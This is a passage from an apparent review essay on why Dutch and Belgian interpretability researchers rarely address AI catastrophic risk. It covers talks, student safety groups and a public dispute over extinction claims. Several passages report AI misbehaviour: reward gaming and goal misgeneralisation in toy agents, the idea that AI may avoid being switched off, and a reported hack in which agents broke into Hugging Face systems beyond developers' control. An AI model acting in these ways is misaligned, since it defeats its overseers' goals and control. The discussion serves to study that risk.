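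Overconfidence seems the most serious of the three for now, because finding a mechanism is much easier than showing that a model has no dangerous ones. Hanna's "greater than" circuit, for example, reveals little about the rest of GPT-2. Orgad and colleagues describe credibly claiming that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as a "largely unsolved" problem, even when the model's weights are public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is also cautious about whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss.

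The older Dutch work is relevant here, whether or not it was meant to address catastrophic risk. The Tilburg group advises running every analysis on an untrained network too, which can help catch false claims to have found deception. The Vrije Universiteit thesis shows that choices such as how to measure faithfulness affect how reliable an explanation method is. This matters as much to a safety team that relies on such methods as it does to a linguist.

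Researchers in Amsterdam have also done explicit safety research outside interpretability. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider how to train AI with human feedback when people can't fully judge what the system has done. Their theory models what the evaluators believe about its behaviour. They describe the theory as a contribution to aligning advanced AI and hope that further work will reduce the risks of such AI.

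### A talk, a panel and the student groups

Before the review appeared, Bereska (2023), a physicist by training, gave two reasons to care about alignment in a talk on 7 November 2023. The first was existential risk. The second was that researchers who make AI more capable might lose their jobs after a public scare about AI, in which case they could move into alignment.

The main argument had three steps. The first was that AI more powerful than humans will probably arrive in the foreseeable future. Bereska cited a forecasting site whose estimate for general AI had moved from 2064 to 2032 in three years. The second was that such AI won't be beneficial by default, because training can go wrong in two ways. The reward may be badly chosen, as when a robot arm meant to stack a LEGO block earns its reward by flipping the block over. Or the reward may be right but the system learns the wrong goal.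 In one experiment, an agent that was meant to visit spheres in a certain order learned to follow another ball that happened to visit them in that order, and it kept following the ball when this no longer earned a reward. The third step was that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off may be useful to systems with very different goals.

The LEGO and ball examples support the second step well. The last step, which turns a malfunction into a possible catastrophe, is much harder to support with toy systems.

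Bereska was also promoting a local group that wanted to make Amsterdam a centre for AI safety, when most attention went to London and the United States. In 2023 the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative held a panel on AI risk, sponsored by ELLIS. Ajeya Cotra, who ran grants for technical safety research at the American funder Open Philanthropy, gave the keynote. The four panellists were Tim Bakker, Eric Nalisnick and Iris Groen of the University of Amsterdam and Jakub Tomczak of Eindhoven. The organisers asked them which scenarios worried them most, from bias to an AI takeover, and whether some problems had no technical solution. Bakker had recently spoken in public about existential risk. The other panellists were willing to discuss the subject, though they may not have shared his concern.

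None of the panellists came from the language groups. Nor did the wider movement depend on those groups, since students did most of the organising. HenningB and Herbert collected these figures in November 2023:

| City | Completed an AI safety course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |

Nearly half of the 162 people who completed a course were in Amsterdam, Groningen or Tilburg, where InDeep has its largest groups. A talk by OpenAI researchers drew more than 1,500 people across four cities. The organisers found plenty of interest in introductory courses but little for students to do afterwards. They particularly lacked senior mentors, and decided to find a way to approach established academics.

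The Amsterdam group, which also calls itself AI Safety Amsterdam, says on its website that its mission is to reduce the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Leon Eshuijs supervises a few master's students there who do research in mechanistic interpretability.

The Groningen group has grown into a national organisation, Safe AI Netherlands, with chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, is a master's student at Groningen who sees interpretability as a condition for trusting AI systems. Müller reports that more than 100 students have taken the organisation's course and that its research hub has four experienced supervisors. Its work includes steering language models through their hidden states and testing whether AI agents obey European law. Its mission of "just and positive" interaction between AI and society is broader than preventing extinction.

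### The public dispute

Some Dutch and Belgian academics have rejected extinction claims outright, but the most prominent of them work in fields other than interpretability. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Rogue superintelligence"), an article for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, van Heezik (2023) interviewed Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does and suits technology companies, which would rather discuss the future than face regulation now. In a speech a few weeks earlier, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted a statement on the risk of extinction and also promised not to rush to regulate.

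Dobbe also saw no scientific evidence for extinction by AI, and thought that the people who feared it were wrong to look for safety in the technology itself. Dobbe argued that nobody can build a safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what context. Engineers who study the safety of whole systems know this, but Dobbe thought the existential-risk movement ignored them. Dobbe wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study all kinds of AI risk. Otherwise governments would practise "safety washing", making a show of concern while leaving companies free to do as they like.

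The point about context is the best of these, and it applies to interpretability too. A hospital couldn't learn from a complete map of a model's circuits whether its doctors will trust the model too much. But the comparison with a hammer is limited, because an AI agent can act by itself and get into situations that nobody planned for.

Joep Meindertsma, who founded the protest group PauseAI, replied in the same article that the lack of evidence mattered less when so much was at stake. Meindertsma preferred to speak of "catastrophic" risks, and worried most about criminals using AI to hack the systems that supply food and other essentials. An AI that finds security holes better than a good hacker would be enough for this, even if it were not superintelligent.

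Meindertsma's experience also complicates the claim that extinction distracts from other harms. Meindertsma helped to write a Dutch petition whose first draft gave existential risk a larger place. The final version concentrated on prejudice, disinformation and privacy, because more people would sign it. Two digital-rights organisations, Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, still refused to sign.

Arguments like Dobbe's appeared mostly in newspapers and magazines. Swoboda, Uuk, the Leuven philosopher Lode Lauwaert and colleagues reconstructed and assessed several of them in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2025), aiming to give them proper academic treatment. So philosophers in the region have engaged with the subject in detail, though researchers who interpret language models mostly have not.

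The dispute reached a wider public in September 2026, when Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator, talked on television about the chance that AI would exterminate humanity. The magazine Vrij Nederland then published a protest letter signed by 11 people. Five held university posts or were about to finish a doctorate: Felienne Hermans (Vrije Universiteit), Antal van den Bosch (Utrecht), Iris van Rooij (Nijmegen), Cynthia Liem (Delft) and Siri Beerends (Twente). The others included journalists, philosophers and software developers. None of the 11 gives interpretability as a specialism. Van den Bosch, an AI developer who has written a book on talking machines, and Liem, who teaches trustworthy AI, come closest. Van Rooij had already argued that current AI systems are poor models of the mind.

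The signatories say that Klöpping probably took the figure of 10 percent from an Anthropic employee, and that they could find no justification for it. They argue that "smarter than people" has no clear meaning, because intelligence isn't a single quantity like temperature, and that an AI system can't "panic", because panic needs a body. They accept that a recent hack by AI agents was serious, but don't think it shows that an AI was trying to escape. They say that agents depend on ordinary software and network connections, which people can monitor and cut off, and that the monitoring may just have been poor.

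They probably mean the hack that Walraven (2026) describes in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published in the Belgian magazine *Apache*. OpenAI's agents reportedly broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took this as a sign that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

The signatories are right that one hack doesn't support such a conclusion, let alone a 10 percent chance of extinction. That figure matches a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, rather than a calculation that anyone can check. But the agents could do damage whether or not they felt panic, and people can cut a network connection only if they notice in time that they need to. According to the signatories, OpenAI stopped the experiment once it discovered what was going on. The incident is therefore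 good evidence that developers can lose control of agents for a while, but weak evidence about anything worse.

Walraven's article summarises the views of independent researchers and scientists who are sceptical of warnings about AI catastrophe. They say the warnings rest on little concrete evidence and make AI look more powerful than it is, while AI is already damaging the environment and the climate. They also say the predictions of doom come from a philosophy that wrongly treats ever more powerful AI as unavoidable. Events that autumn gave some support to their suspicion. After weeks of alarm, the heads of the largest AI companies met Donald Trump and left with an agreement of just over 300 words.

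Still, Walraven goes too far in writing that "AI scientists" don't think people should fear superintelligence. Five days later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an earlier survey of over 4,000 researchers that pointed the other way. Researchers can want a slower pace without expecting extinction, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But AI researchers have no single view, and many of those who want to stop development evidently don't regard more powerful AI as unavoidable.

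Prominent Belgians disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. In *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie*, a 2024 article by the Flemish sceptics' organisation SKEPP, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh called an AI takeover a myth. He argued that people made AI and still operate it, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, citing Trump's ministers as proof. He also argued that stories about a takeover draw attention away from the people behind the machines.

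Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), used the same article to correct people who underestimate AI. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, he compared politicians to those in the film *Don't Look Up*, who ignore an approaching disaster. The real politicians had talked about which country would control AI rather than about its dangers. For Ginis, those dangers include unemployment, disinformation and AI that makes decisions beyond human control, so there is no need to choose between present and future harms.

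Ginis returned to the subject in 2026, when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. According to VUB, Ginis told Flemish television that self-improving AI would mark a new threshold in AI safety, and that governments and researchers needed to think carefully about how to govern the most advanced models.

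The figure for code weakens Coeckelbergh's argument, although a sceptic could call Anthropic's warning advertising, because the company published it while preparing to sell shares to the public. Intelligence alone may not bring power, but people can hand power over gradually as they delegate more work and check less of it.

### Reasons for the distance

The distance between this research and catastrophic risk may have no specifically Dutch or Belgian cause. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk. Karanam's survey suggests that most researchers anywhere would have left such work out of their plans.

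The researchers' backgrounds partly explain this. Zuidema has a doctorate in linguistics, and Kamp studied Spanish, intercultural communication and linguistics before joining InDeep. People with this training looked inside networks to learn about grammar, and they had good questions to work on long before extinction became a public topic. Bereska came from physics and began with the alignment problem. Hanna shows that the two interests can go together. The field's roots in linguistics explain where it started, but not why so few people have since added a safety aim.

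Funding probably matters too. InDeep's public grant is for work with outside partners such as Deloitte, and a consultancy that has to explain a model's decision to a client has no immediate use for research on deceptive superhuman systems. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, supported both Lang and Forré's work and Hanna's 2024 study of circuits. Dobbe made a similar link in 2023, complaining that money from such funders was drawing students into existential risk. But researchers choose whom to ask for money, so the pattern doesn't show whether the funding or the interest came first. Public money also doesn't rule out an interest in catastrophic risk, since Nalisnick, who sat on the Amsterdam panel, had a Dutch public grant for responsible AI.

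A third explanation is that researchers think present harms deserve priority. Dobbe has said so, and the signatories of the letter complained that frightening images push more important questions aside. InDeep and the Antwerp group study bias and explanations for loan applicants, but that does not show that they share this view. Researchers may work on a problem because it is tractable or funded by a grant and still think another problem is worse.

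The shortage of mentors that the student groups reported in 2023 may also keep interpretability research separate from safety work. Students who want to combine the two need a supervisor, and the experienced interpretability researchers nearby mostly work on other questions. Students who can't find one may go abroad or change subject, which leaves few people to supervise the next group. Safe AI Netherlands now has its four supervisors, but AI Safety Amsterdam is still advertising for researchers willing to supervise students.
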